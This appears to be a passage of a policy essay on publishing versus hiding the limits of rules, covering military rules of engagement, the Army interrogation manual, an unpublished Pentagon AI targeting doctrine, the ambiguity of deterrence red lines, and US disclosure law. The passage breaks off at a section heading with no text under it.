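NATO's force in Afghanistan, ISAF, did publish parts of its rules. General David Petraeus, who succeeded McChrystal, issued a new directive on the use of force on 1 August 2010, and ISAF's *Gen. Petraeus updates guidance on use of force* (2010) contains the unclassified portions. Before using "fires" (weapons such as bombs and artillery), a commander had to determine that no civilians were present. A commander who couldn't assess the risk to civilians could use fires only under two conditions. ISAF removed those conditions from the public text, saying only that they concerned the risk to its own and Afghan forces.

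A Taliban fighter who read this would learn that having civilians nearby usually protected him from air strikes, which he could probably have guessed. He wouldn't learn how hard he could press a patrol before the protection ended. If ISAF had published the two conditions, he could have tried to stay just short of them.

Afghan villagers could read what the foreign troops had promised and complain if the troops broke that promise. The public text also barred subordinate commanders from further restricting the use of force without Petraeus's approval, and it stressed the right of self-defence. Soldiers who suspected their superiors of adding restrictions could check the text.

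Civilians sometimes need to know the exact line, not just the principle behind it. In Marjah, a young Afghan ran towards a group of Marines during a gun battle. They shouted a warning, fired a flare and then a warning shot, and killed him when he kept running. Officers said afterwards that he appeared to be mentally ill and had panicked. The warnings were meant to show him where the line was before he reached it, but he couldn't respond to them. Published limits wouldn't have helped him either, though they might help a driver who wonders why soldiers are firing flares.

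In October 2017 Defense Secretary Jim Mattis disclosed more than ISAF had by describing a change in the secret part of the rules. Senators, including John McCain, had pressed him for details of the war plan. Mattis told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he had removed a "proximity requirement", which concerned how close the enemy was to Afghan or American-advised troops. Under the old rules, American aircraft in Afghanistan could strike Taliban fighters who were shooting at or otherwise threatening American or Afghan forces. Under the new rules, aircraft could seek out fighters simply because they belonged to the Taliban.

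According to The New York Times, the change had not yet reached the troops as an order. The newspaper objected that Mattis had warned Taliban fighters their refuges were no longer safe, before any American pilot could act on the new rules. David Barno, a retired general who had led the war for almost two years, wondered why Mattis hadn't spoken in a closed hearing. A Pentagon spokesman didn't deny that the change had yet to take effect, but he strongly disagreed that Mattis had said anything in public that would endanger troops or help the enemy.

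Mattis's disclosure was less useful to the Taliban than news of a tighter rule would have been, because it told them they had lost a place to hide rather than gained one. They would have discovered the change after the first few strikes, so his testimony probably gave up only the surprise of those strikes. Some fighters may have moved in time, but the warning also gave all the others a reason to scatter and travel more carefully, which makes it harder for them to fight. The New York Times quoted officers who found the testimony odd, but reported no case of a Taliban unit that moved because of it.

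Mattis did keep other things secret. At the same hearing, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked whether he would be honest with the public about how many troops he was sending and what they would do. He said he would not if it meant telling the enemy something helpful.

### The interrogation manual

Interrogation is a better test of publication than the battlefield rules, because the US government decided to publish its whole list of methods and later had to defend that decision. Before that decision, in July 2005, McCain introduced an amendment, printed in the Congressional Record, providing that nobody in the Defense Department's custody should face any interrogation technique "not authorized by and listed in" the Army's manual. The list would then set the legal limit, so a secret annex would amount to a secret law.

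JURIST's *Army interrogation proposals could impede talks on detainee amendment* (2005) reported in December that the Army had given preliminary approval to a ten-page classified annex to its interrogation manual. By May 2006, the manual and annex were nearly complete, according to the Los Angeles Times. WRVO's *Manual Outlines Approved Interrogation Methods* (2006) reported that the White House and the Pentagon wanted one set of techniques for lawful combatants and another, presumably harsher, for unlawful ones. Some lawmakers wanted the Pentagon to publish the entire annex.

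Human Rights Watch argued that soldiers would take a classified section to mean that some prisoners had less protection from ill-treatment than others. It took this argument to McCain and Senator Carl Levin, who pressed the Pentagon to change its plan. Some officials feared that prisoners would prepare for published techniques, but Congress replied that secrecy would cast doubt on American compliance with the Geneva Conventions.

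The Pentagon gave up the classified section in June. JURIST's *US military will not classify parts of new interrogation field manual* reported that the Pentagon would either publish the techniques meant for that section or abandon them. Publication therefore affected what the rules allowed as well as who could read them, because the Army had to do without any technique it didn't want to defend in public.

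The manual that came out in September contained three new techniques. In "Mutt and Jeff", one interrogator acts friendly and another acts hostile. In "false flag", the interrogator pretends not to be American. "Separation" keeps a prisoner apart from others so that they can't agree on a story. Interrogators could use separation only on unlawful combatants. A four-star commander had to approve its use, and a second general or admiral had to review each plan.

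Lieutenant General Kimmons wanted the whole list published partly so that soldiers would have clear training. At the Department of Defense briefing, he said he feared that soldiers who learned some techniques from a secret text and others from a public one would mix them up. They might then use a technique on all prisoners when the Army had approved it only for certain ones.

Kimmons made a related argument about separation. If the manual had left it out, he said, people in the field would have decided whether to use it. Naming the technique let the Army train interrogators to a standard, limit how long they kept someone apart and require senior approval.

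Even so, some of the published limits were inexact. The manual prohibited sensory deprivation, which it defined as the almost complete loss of light, noise and other stimuli. A reporter asked whether interrogators could keep a prisoner in the dark for long periods without restricting his other senses. Kimmons said he didn't think the manual explicitly addressed this. Cully Stimson, the Pentagon official responsible for detainee policy, said lawyers and commanders would settle such questions when they reviewed each interrogation plan, so a prisoner could not have learned the answer by studying the manual.

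In January 2009, on his second day as president, Barack Obama ordered interrogators to follow the manual with anyone in American custody. The public list now covered the CIA as well as the military. Time noted that the manual prohibited waterboarding, which the CIA had used.

In April 2009 Obama released Justice Department memos describing the CIA's earlier interrogation techniques. Michael Hayden, who had just left office as CIA director, and Michael Mukasey, a former attorney general, objected in the *Wall Street Journal* that terrorists now knew the absolute limit of what American interrogators could do, and that they could train for it. They added that terrorists had already made the Army's techniques less effective by training for them.

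Obama replied that the press had already described the CIA's techniques widely and that he had ended their use. Kimmons had addressed a different part of the objection in 2006, when he said that abuse produces no good intelligence and that the Army's successes came from skilled interrogators who combined authorised methods. If he was right, a good interrogation is not weakened when the prisoner knows he will not be waterboarded.

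How much a prisoner gains from reading the list depends on the technique. One approach in the manual is to bring in a thick file on him, padded with blank paper if necessary, so that he thinks the interrogator knows everything. A prisoner who has read this will be suspicious of thick files. But he still can't tell whether his is padded, because he doesn't know what the interrogator knows, which differs from case to case like a cryptographer's key.

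The "silent" approach is more vulnerable to a prisoner who recognises it. The interrogator says nothing, looks the prisoner in the eye and waits for him to become nervous, but the prisoner can wait too. It is therefore plausible that adversaries could train against some of the listed techniques, but neither Hayden's warning nor Kimmons's assurance included a measurement of how much such training changed what prisoners said.

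Some of the published limits protect people outside the interrogation room. The manual forbids interrogators from posing as doctors, chaplains, journalists or members of the Red Cross. The ban is more useful if prisoners know about it, because a wounded prisoner who suspects the doctor is an interrogator may refuse treatment.

In 2011 Senator Kelly Ayotte tried to bring the classified annex back. According to HuffPost's *An Odd Thanksgiving Proposal*, an opinion article against the idea, her amendment would have required one and let interrogators use techniques outside the manual on "high-value" detainees. Congress did not adopt it. Instead, the defence authorization act for 2016 limits interrogators throughout the federal government to the manual's techniques, with an exception for law enforcement. It also requires the manual to stay public and the Pentagon to publish any revision 30 days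 before it takes effect.

### An unpublished doctrine on AI and targeting

No similar law has kept the Pentagon's current targeting doctrine public. The doctrine sets out how American forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon revised it in April 2026 without announcing the change, and Bloomberg described the new text in June after reviewing it. The document isn't classified, but the Pentagon hasn't released it. Earlier editions appeared online, sometimes after Freedom of Information Act requests, and the newest public edition dates from 2018.

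The doctrine's new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates each action. It also discusses future systems in which AI would initiate actions while people monitor them, and says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them.

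The military's statements to Bloomberg gave no reason for withholding the text. The Joint Staff, the senior officers' organisation responsible for the doctrine, said the revision followed several years of study and included more on preventing civilian harm. The usual argument for secrecy is that an enemy could exploit the details. An enemy who knew exactly when a person had to approve a strike, for example, might create so many false targets that nobody could review them in time.

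But a doctrine is closer to the posted speed limit than to the speed at which police start writing tickets. To flood the reviewers with false targets, an enemy would need to know how a particular system works and what its operators' orders are, and the Pentagon could keep both secret while publishing the doctrine. The Pentagon's decision not to classify the document also suggests that officials didn't think the text itself would seriously endanger national security.

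The first argument for publication is that outsiders could compare the doctrine with what officials say about it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That statement and the new chapter can both be accurate, because the statement is about the present and the chapter is mostly about the future. But someone who read only the statement would not know that the military is planning for something else.

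The public rules don't fill the gap. A 2023 directive requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, points out that it leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation. The phrase also doesn't resolve a problem that critics raised at a hearing in Washington in September 2026. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported their concern that people's formal power to approve a machine's choices may mean little if they can't keep up with it.

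Published doctrine also lets Congress ask specific questions. POGO, a group that monitors the US government, recommends in *Questions Congress Should Ask About Caribbean Boat Strikes* that members question officials about the known stages of the targeting process, because officials might otherwise use its complexity to avoid answering. Congress is now writing its own rules for military AI. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the Senate's draft defence bill would require that commanders or operators can supervise, intervene in or stop a system's use of force.

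Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) asks every state to explain in its doctrine how it will keep protecting civilians when it uses AI. An army can do this without publishing its rules of engagement. Just Security's *Biden's New Counterterrorism Policy Guidance Further Entrenches the Forever War* (2022) made the same distinction about a classified policy on drone strikes, arguing that some rules may have to stay secret but that the government could surely disclose the essentials.

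*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes a report published by a congressional watchdog in October 2026, in which officials said that the Pentagon's AI projects don't always closely follow its guidelines. When the Pentagon has published its guidelines, anyone can look them up and judge how serious the departures are. If a later report finds that commanders departed from the April doctrine, the public will be able to compare their conduct only with the 2018 edition, unless the Pentagon releases the new one.

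## Do precise or vague red lines deter better?

Unlike rules of engagement, a red line restricts the other side. A government declares a limit and says or hints that it will retaliate against any state that crosses it.

Police lose almost nothing by imposing a fine, and they impose so many that drivers can learn how often it happens. But carrying out a military threat may hurt the threatener nearly as much as the target, and opponents may test a red line once or never. They therefore have to judge whether the threatener would really act.

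This adds a term to the driver's calculation from the first section: *c*, the chance that the threatener retaliates once a state has crossed the line. *L* is still the chance that a step is over the line, but *p* now includes the chance of showing who took it, and *F* is the damage from retaliation. A state that would gain *g* from a hostile step goes ahead when

*g* > *p* × *L* × *c* × *F*.

Precise wording changes *L*, the chance the state sees that a step is over the line, while *c* is the threat's credibility. Suppose *g* is 2, *F* is 100, *p* is 1 and *c* is 0.5. A precise line makes *L* zero for any step short of it, so the state takes that step. If the line is vague and the state sees a 10% chance that the step is over it, the expected damage is 5, which is more than *g*, so the state holds back. But if *c* falls to 0.1, the expected damage is only 1, and the state goes ahead. A historian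 who knows only that the state went ahead can't tell whether it doubted that the step was over the line or that the threat would be carried out.

### Small steps

The American economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, describes a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. No step is much worse than what they have just tolerated.

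Political scientists call this salami tactics. *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the name to the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have cut off his rivals "like slices of salami".

Suppose a country owns 20 equally valuable small islands, and a war would harm it as much as losing 10 of them. The country would fight a rival that seized all 20 at once. But if the rival takes one a year, fighting for any single island does ten times as much harm as losing it, so the country may lose them all without a war. It could fight for the first island to keep the other 19, but to deter the rival it has to convince the rival beforehand that it would.

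Schelling thought that states convince each other by tying their commitments together. He imagined the United States letting the Soviet Union have California and then fighting for Texas, which nobody would have had reason to expect. The United States has to defend California partly because, if it didn't, no line further east would be believable.

A conspicuous line is a believable place to stop. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), a blog post, reprints passages from Schelling's book about limits that enemies observe during a war. He points out that two sides can settle on "no gas" without discussing it, whereas "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom. Rivers and national borders work the same way because they are already on everybody's map.

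This argument favours conspicuous limits, and exact limits aren't always conspicuous. A limit of ten nuclear weapons is as exact as a limit of none, but an enemy who has used ten will wonder why he shouldn't use an eleventh. The police can enforce an arbitrary speed limit of 57 km/h because they can fine a driver for going one kilometre per hour too fast, but a government can't easily start a war over an equally small violation.

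### Gaps in the line

In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, Dan Altman (2015) argues that states in a crisis often look for grey areas in each other's red lines and take as much as they can without openly firing on anyone. Such a gain is a fait accompli if the state seizes it without asking, so that the other side has to accept it or act to reverse it. Many scholars instead describe a crisis as a contest to show who is more willing to fight.

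One of his two case studies is the Berlin blockade. In June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals to the western half of Berlin, which American, British and French troops occupied. The blockade was not an attack, so the Western governments would have had to risk starting a fight to reopen the roads. They flew in supplies instead, which left the Soviet Union to decide whether to shoot down unarmed transport planes. It did not shoot, and it lifted the blockade after 11 months.

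Altman also collected every case since 1918 in which a state seized territory by fait accompli. States gained territory this way far more often than by threatening the owner into giving it up. Two-thirds of the seizures targeted geographical grey areas, either islands between two countries' main territories or places where the border was unclear.

The figure supports Schelling's case for clear limits, but it doesn't isolate the effect of unclear ones. Uncertain ownership may make a state think it can take a place without a war, but it may also be why the state claims the place at all. The two-thirds figure would be more informative if we also knew what share of the islands and borders that nobody seized were grey areas. The other third of the land grabs were in neither kind of place.

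More precise red lines would not prevent every evasion. A state can stop a convoy or fly over a border and call it an accident if anyone objects, or it can send soldiers as "volunteers", as Schelling says Soviet-bloc countries did. These methods work by lowering *p*, the chance that the threatener can prove who is responsible.

The red line that is easiest to check may be in the wrong place. Altman and Miller, writing about threats against states that seek nuclear weapons, list three possible lines: enriching uranium, building a weapon and testing one. A test is hard to hide, but a state can build a usable weapon without testing it, so it could already be armed before it crosses that line. A state would cross a line at enrichment well before it had a weapon, but so would countries that want fuel for power stations.

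A briefing from NSI (2018), a research company, warns that a clear declared policy "is no panacea" against faits accomplis and that tripwires often work better. A tripwire is a small force stationed where an attacker can't advance without fighting it, such as the Western garrisons in Berlin. It makes retaliation more likely because a government finds it hard to stay out of a war in which its own soldiers have already died. But NSI adds that putting the troops there can itself provoke the adversary.

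### Reasons to stay vague

A precise line may imply permission for everything short of it. The usual example is Dean Acheson's speech of January 1950, in which the American secretary of state described a defence perimeter that left out South Korea. North Korea invaded that June, and the United States went to war to defend a country it had seemed to exclude. Thomas Schelling knew of no decisive evidence that the speech had influenced the decision to invade, and he noted that Acheson had also mentioned United Nations obligations that would cover such a country.

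A precise threat also commits whoever makes it. In September 1962, President Kennedy publicly warned against putting offensive missiles in Cuba. Soviet leaders had approved the plan months earlier, so the warning came too late to shape it. When Kennedy learned of the missiles in October, he told his advisers he should have said in September that the United States didn't care. But because he had warned against them, he thought doing nothing would increase the danger.

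(His warning was fairly exact about what he forbade and vague about what he would do. This combination leaves less room for small steps than a vague prohibition, and it still gives the threatener a choice of responses.)

Some vagueness is unavoidable, since no country will go to war because a few drunken soldiers wandered over its border. Schelling thought vagueness could also be useful. A state that sometimes reacts when it doesn't have to makes small steps risky, and he compared this to setting occasional booby traps at random instead of a reliable tripwire. The random patrols and inspections described earlier work similarly, except that the police can carry them out without risking a war. If a government never reacts to small steps, its opponents will gradually learn that those steps are safe.

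### Who gains from ambiguity?

Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, analyse a different kind of ambiguity, about whether a country has advanced weapons. A big power faces a small power that begins without them. The game has four steps:

1. The big power sends a tough or a conciliatory message, which costs it nothing.
2. The small power secretly decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail.
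3. The small power admits or refuses inspectors, who never make mistakes.
4. The big power decides whether to attack.

The big power may be a dove, which never attacks; a hawk, which always does; or an opportunist, which attacks a country it knows to be unarmed but not an armed one with a normal leader. The small power doesn't know which it faces. There is also a small chance that the small power's leader is "crazy", meaning he might share the weapons with terrorists, and inspectors can't tell whether he is.

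Suppose the big power has a 30% chance of being a dove, 60% of being an opportunist and 10% of being a hawk. The small power loses 10 from an attack if it is unarmed and 6 if it is armed. Suppose also that when nobody knows whether the small power is armed, a hawk always attacks and an opportunist usually does, so the chance of an attack is 60%.

| | Everyone knows whether it is armed | Nobody else knows |
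| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of attack if unarmed | 70% | 60% |
| Chance of attack if armed | 10% | 60% |
| Average loss if unarmed | 7 | 6 |
| Average loss if armed | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| What the weapons save | 6.4 | 2.4 |

If the programme costs 1.2 and succeeds half the time, it is worth 3.2 when everyone will know the result, so the small power certainly starts it. Under ambiguity it is worth exactly the 1.2 it costs, so the small power may or may not start it, which is enough to keep the big power uncertain whether it is armed. Ambiguity is therefore a cheap substitute for weapons, and Baliga and Sjöström conclude that forcing inspections on a country can make it more likely to arm.

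In this version of the game, an armed country with a normal leader hides its weapons, because the big power would take a display of them as a sign that the leader was crazy, and attack.

Hawks and doves both favor ambiguity because information about the small power's weapons wouldn't change what they do, and they would rather the small power didn't arm. Opportunists can use the information, so some of them prefer inspections unless ambiguity reduces arming by a great deal. When messages matter, these opportunists send the tough message, which amounts to a demand for inspections. Hawks and doves both send the conciliatory message, so that message reassures the small power only if hawks are rare enough.

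Ambiguity doesn't necessarily help the small power. In the example, its average loss, including the cost of the programme, is 5 when everything is known and 6 under ambiguity. Ambiguity protects it from some opportunists when it is unarmed, but when it is armed, others attack because they can't see the weapons that would have deterred them.

Baliga and Sjöström cite Saddam Hussein, who had no weapons of mass destruction in the late 1990s. He refused to remove all doubt about this because he thought the truth would encourage his enemies to attack, but the United States invaded in 2003.

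The model is about hiding what a government owns, while a vague red line hides what it would do, so the model applies only by analogy. It suggests that vagueness is most useful to a government that might not fight, because opponents can't tell it from one that would. A government that is certain to fight has more reason to be clear, if others believe it.

### Taiwan

In the 1950s the United States was vague about whether it would defend Quemoy, a small island close to the Chinese coast held by Chiang Kai-shek's government on Taiwan. President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said the United States might or might not respond to an attack on the island, depending on whether they judged it to be part of an attack on Taiwan itself.

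China shelled Quemoy heavily in 1958 but didn't capture it. The vague threat may have deterred China, or the American warships nearby may have done so regardless of what Dulles had said. Vagueness didn't keep the United States free to leave, though. Schelling thought the United States may have regretted its commitment to Quemoy by 1958 and had no graceful way out, partly because China kept up enough pressure to make any withdrawal look like a retreat.

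After the United States broke off formal relations with Taiwan in 1979, the main ambiguity was whether it would fight at all. A law passed that year calls any use of force against Taiwan a matter of "grave concern" but doesn't promise to defend it. The policy is meant to restrain Taiwan as well as China, since a Taiwanese government sure of American protection might declare independence.

China has not invaded Taiwan while the United States has left unclear whether it would defend the island. The ambiguity may have deterred China, but so may a belief in Beijing that the United States would probably fight, or the difficulty of landing an army across more than 100 kilometres of sea. Meanwhile, China has taken small steps that no American threat clearly covered, such as sending military aircraft across the middle of the strait.

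A change in wording could help separate these explanations. President Biden said several times in 2021 and 2022 that the United States would defend Taiwan, but each time his officials said the policy hadn't changed. Chinese flights across the middle of the strait became routine after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan in August 2022. These events don't show how China would respond to a clear promise that the United States stood by.

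### Syria

On 20 August 2012 President Obama said his red line in Syria was seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". He said this would change his calculus, but he didn't say how he would respond. By June 2013 his government had concluded that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons several times on a small scale, and it responded by promising the rebels military support.

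These chemical attacks look like salami tactics against a vague red line, because Obama's phrase "a whole bunch" didn't clearly rule out small-scale use. But President Assad may equally have thought that Obama wouldn't respond to any chemical attack.

The attack of 21 August 2013 is easier to interpret. It killed more than 1,400 people by the American government's estimate, and it crossed Obama's red line on any reading of his words. With *L* close to one, the wording can't explain why Assad's forces went ahead. They may have doubted that Obama would act, or hoped that he couldn't prove who was responsible, since Syria denied the attack and Russia blamed the rebels. The vague wording may still have contributed if months of small attacks without a military response had made the threat less believable.

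The threat then regained some of its force. Providence's *Force Short of War* (2021) recounts how Obama announced plans for limited air strikes but then made a deal with Assad and Russia to remove Syria's chemical weapons instead. International inspectors oversaw the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Assad would have had little reason to give them up if he had been sure the US wouldn't strike. But the deal didn't end chemical attacks, and Syrian forces used the nerve agent sarin again in 2017.

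The Syrian case shows that even a clear breach can happen when the threat behind a red line is in doubt. It doesn't show whether a precise line would have prevented the smaller attacks.

### NATO and cyberattacks

Article 5 of NATO's treaty treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all. At their 2014 summit in Wales, the allies declared that a cyberattack could also trigger Article 5, but that they would decide case by case. In 2021 they added that a series of smaller attacks might together amount to an armed attack. This directly addresses salami tactics, although the allies didn't say how many attacks it would take. The treaty is also vague about the response, because each member takes "such action as it deems necessary".

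The case for vague red lines depends on attackers being able to control the damage they do well enough to aim just below a published threshold, as taxpayers and chipmakers do with published limits. Hackers may lack that control. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the American and British governments blamed on the Russian military, began as an attack on Ukraine and spread to companies around the world. The White House later put the damage at about $10 billion. Hackers who can't predict the damage to within billions of dollars would struggle to stay just under a published figure.

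NATO doesn't publish which cyberattacks would lead it to invoke Article 5, but the line becomes less vague in practice as attackers see what the allies tolerate. NATO didn't invoke the article over NotPetya. In 2022, Albania blamed Iran for a cyberattack that disrupted Albanian government services. Albania considered asking its allies to invoke Article 5, but decided against it and cut off diplomatic relations with Iran.

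The hackers may have carried out these attacks because they thought the attacks fell below the line, doubted that 30 or so governments would agree to retaliate, or expected to be able to deny responsibility. It is also unclear what has prevented worse attacks, since a state that wants to do serious damage may prefer missiles. The allies have never published a threshold, so there is no period with a precise line to compare with the period of the vague one.

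## What does it cost to keep a boundary secret?

A government with no plans to attack NATO can stay below the alliance's threshold without knowing where it is. But most restrictions also cover people who would willingly comply if they knew the limits, and hiding the limits from adversaries hides them from these people too.

### Costs to people who aren't adversaries

People who don't know exactly where a limit is may cross it by accident, but they are more likely to give up lawful acts that might be over it. Similarly, banks may avoid good loans when regulators keep their stress-test models secret. This loss is hard to measure because nobody records the lawful things that people decided not to do.

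Secrecy also lets officials treat similar people differently. If the police fine one driver at 54 km/h and ignore another at 60, the first driver can't show that the police departed from their usual tolerance, because they never announced it.

Mistakes in a hidden rule tend to last longer because fewer people can notice them. *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) describes a fingerprint system meant to stop known terrorists from entering the United States. Two outside researchers, Lawrence Wein and Manas Baveja, analysed it using performance figures for fingerprint readers that a government institute had put on its website. They found that a terrorist could exploit the system by making his fingerprints harder to read, a possibility its managers had never considered. They also found that scanning more fingers from anyone with poor prints would improve the system, even against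 a terrorist who knew exactly how it worked. The government began to adopt a version of this remedy.

Allies need the information as well. Alaska's main telephone exchange is in Seattle, but Seattle officials didn't understand its importance until outside analysts pointed it out. In Shapiro and Siegel's survey of 186 American homeland security officials, one local planner complained that he often couldn't get the details he needed, although "the lack of specific information would not discourage a terrorist".

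Some adversaries learn the secret limits anyway. Officials who apply a rule know its limits, and they take that knowledge with them if they go to work for the companies they used to inspect. Other adversaries find the limits by testing them. The people least likely to learn the limits are therefore those who encounter the rule once, don't test it and can't afford an adviser who used to enforce it.

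### What American law allows the government to hide

American courts can strike down a criminal law under the constitutional guarantee of due process if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Supreme Court explained that vague laws trap innocent people without warning and invite arbitrary enforcement. When vague laws touch on free speech, they also lead people to avoid speech that the law allows.

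Under a 1992 Chicago law, if police saw someone they reasonably believed to be a gang member loitering with anyone else, they had to order the whole group to move on, and anyone who disobeyed committed a crime. The law defined loitering vaguely, as staying in one place "with no apparent purpose". In three years the police gave more than 89,000 of these orders and arrested more than 42,000 people. An internal police order confined enforcement to certain areas, which the city wouldn't disclose. The Supreme Court struck down the law in *City of Chicago v. Morales* (1999), mainly because it left so much to each officer's judgment. The internal order didn't save the law, because a person arrested outside the chosen areas couldn't have used the order as a defence.

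But a law can give fair notice without stating its exact limits. In *Boyce Motor Lines v. United States* (1952), the Court upheld a rule that told drivers carrying explosives to avoid tunnels and crowded streets "so far as practicable". It reasoned that someone who deliberately goes very close to forbidden conduct can fairly be made to bear the risk of crossing the line.

The Freedom of Information Act makes a similar distinction for federal records. Agencies must publish their general rules, and they can't penalise someone under a rule they failed to publish unless that person knew about it. Anyone can request other records, but agencies can withhold those covered by the Act's nine exemptions.

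*Crooker v. ATF* (1981) concerned a manual that the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms used to train new agents in surveillance. Michael Crooker requested the manual, and the Bureau withheld parts of it under Exemption 2 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers records "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency". The federal appeals court in Washington agreed, holding that an agency could withhold mainly internal material if releasing it would significantly risk helping people get around the law. The court stressed that the manual contained no "secret law", because it told agents how to watch people and didn't regulate what those people could do.

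Congress put a similar test into Exemption 7(E) in 1986. Agencies can withhold law enforcement techniques, as well as guidelines for investigations or prosecutions whose release "could reasonably be expected to risk circumvention of the law". Agencies kept using the *Crooker* reading of Exemption 2 for records outside law enforcement. The Navy relied on it to refuse Glen Milner, a Puget Sound resident who asked for data and maps showing how far an explosion at a local weapons depot might cause damage. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that Exemption 2 covers only matters such as hiring, pay and working conditions. An agency that fears circumvention now has to rely on another ground, such as Exemption 7(E), formal classification or a specific statute.

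"Public rule, secret check" roughly describes the result but omits the enforced line, the point at which the government acts. In 2010 the federal appeals court in New York explained Exemption 7(E) with two examples. Telling tax investigators to look closely at cash businesses is a technique, while telling them to charge only people who evade more than $100,000 is a guideline. The $100,000 is an enforced line, like the 57 km/h in the speeding example, and is separate from both the tax law and the methods of checking compliance. An agency may keep such a line secret if publishing it would risk helping people evade the law, so the government can often hide its speeding tolerance even though it has to publish the speed limit.

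Under the tax code, no law requires the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to disclose its standards for selecting returns to audit, or the data behind them, if the Treasury determines that disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement. For example, if taxpayers knew that the IRS examined charitable deductions above 10% of income, some would invent deductions of 9%. Congress added this exemption in 1981, two years after Susan and Philip Long won an appeal in their lawsuit for some of the data.

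A secret audit standard is easier to defend than a secret tax because it doesn't change how much anyone owes, but it still determines who is audited. In 2023, academic and Treasury economists with access to confidential returns estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at about three to five times the rate of others, although it doesn't collect information on race. Much of the gap came from audits for wrongly claimed credits for low-paid workers. Taxpayers couldn't have established this from their own audit letters.

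The distinction between rule and check doesn't hold when being selected is the penalty. Someone on the No Fly List can't board a plane, whether or not they have broken a law. In 2014 a federal judge in Oregon ruled that the government's procedures gave people on the list too little notice and too little chance to contest their listing.

### When publication helps defenders more

Exemption 7(E) asks whether disclosure would help someone evade the law. Shapiro and Siegel ask whether it would help the defenders more. They sort the information that terrorists might use into three types:

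- organisational information is about the terrorists themselves, such as documents captured from al-Qaeda;
- general information, such as data on electricity networks, could help someone discover weaknesses that the government doesn't know about;
- target-specific information describes a weakness the government already knows.

They think it is usually better to publish organisational information, because many researchers will study it to help the government and few to help terrorists.

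Publishing general information speeds up both the government's search for weaknesses to repair and terrorists' search for targets. Suppose that each month the government's side has a 2% chance of finding a particular weakness and the terrorists have a 1% chance. The terrorists will find it first about one time in three. If publication raises the monthly chances to 8% and 2%, they will find it first only about one time in five, even though their own monthly chance has doubled. But if publication raises both chances to 3%, they will find it first half the time. In Shapiro and Siegel's model, a terrorist group that expects the government to make repairs quickly also has less reason to keep looking, so it attacks sooner and usually hits a less valuable target.

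These invented numbers depend on how well each side can use the information. Shapiro and Siegel suggest judging a group's ability to do so by its size and whether it has a safe place to work. The Weather Underground, a small American group of the 1970s, could do almost no research, while al-Qaeda in Afghanistan in the 1990s had people assigned to it.

With target-specific information, publication makes it more likely that terrorists know about a weakness but can make an attack on it less likely to succeed. Suppose they attack any weak site they know about:

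| | Chance they know | Chance an attack succeeds | Overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obscure weakness, secret | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Familiar weakness, secret | 70% | 50% | 35% |
| Either weakness, published | 90% | 20% | 18% |

Publishing the familiar weakness halves the risk, while publishing the obscure one nearly doubles it. By this reasoning, Shapiro and Siegel would be more willing to publish information about trains carrying dangerous chemicals a few blocks from the US Capitol than about airport swabs that miss a certain explosive. Anyone can see the trains, but a terrorist would need considerable research to discover the flaw in the swabs. Protecting one site can also send attackers to another, so the government has to consider potential targets together.

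Publication sometimes helps by embarrassing an owner into acting. American power companies began to take stockpiling spare transformers seriously only after many articles had described the danger. Officials could instead tell the owner privately, but the owner may not want to pay for a fix. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised the list of threats that power plants must be able to defeat, it left out some weapons because the industry considered them too expensive to defend against. Private sharing works even less well for general information, because officials have to know in advance which expert would spot the problem, and nobody had thought to ask Wein and Baveja.

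In their model, Shapiro and Siegel assume that the government wants what is best for society, but they admit that real officials may withhold information because they fear blame if terrorists attack a site they have just described. They use the model and a set of cases to identify when openness could reduce attacks, but they do not measure whether it has.

It also supports publishing a boundary less strongly than publishing a weakness. The risk in the last row of the table falls because somebody repairs the site, but a speed tolerance usually has no flaw to repair.

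### What openness costs

Disclosure has drawbacks even when there is no adversary. Agencies have to find and review the records people request, and officials speak less frankly if they expect the public to read what they say. In *The Transparency Tax*, Woods (2018) argues that disclosure also does deeper harm, because people can no longer support the same rule while giving different accounts of what their support means.

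One of his examples is a rebel group that wants advice from the Red Cross on how to avoid killing civilians but can't be seen to give in to foreign pressure, so it meets the Red Cross's experts in private while publicly denouncing the organization. If the meetings were public, the group might refuse the advice. Similarly, two judges may agree on who should win a case but not on why, and they can decide the case together only if they don't have to give a reason.

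Woods separates four things a government can be open about: what a rule requires, why it exists, who is behind it and who gets to know about it. A town can tell every driver to stop at a sign without revealing whether it put the sign there for safety or because shopkeepers wanted more people walking past. He concludes that governments can usually be fully open about what a rule requires without losing much support, because most of the useful ambiguity is in the other three. This fits the idea of a public rule, but it concerns political support and doesn't show whether an adversary could exploit the text. Woods presents his examples as illustrations and acknowledges that he assumes openness would have made things worse, which closer examination may not confirm.

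### The unpublished White House framework

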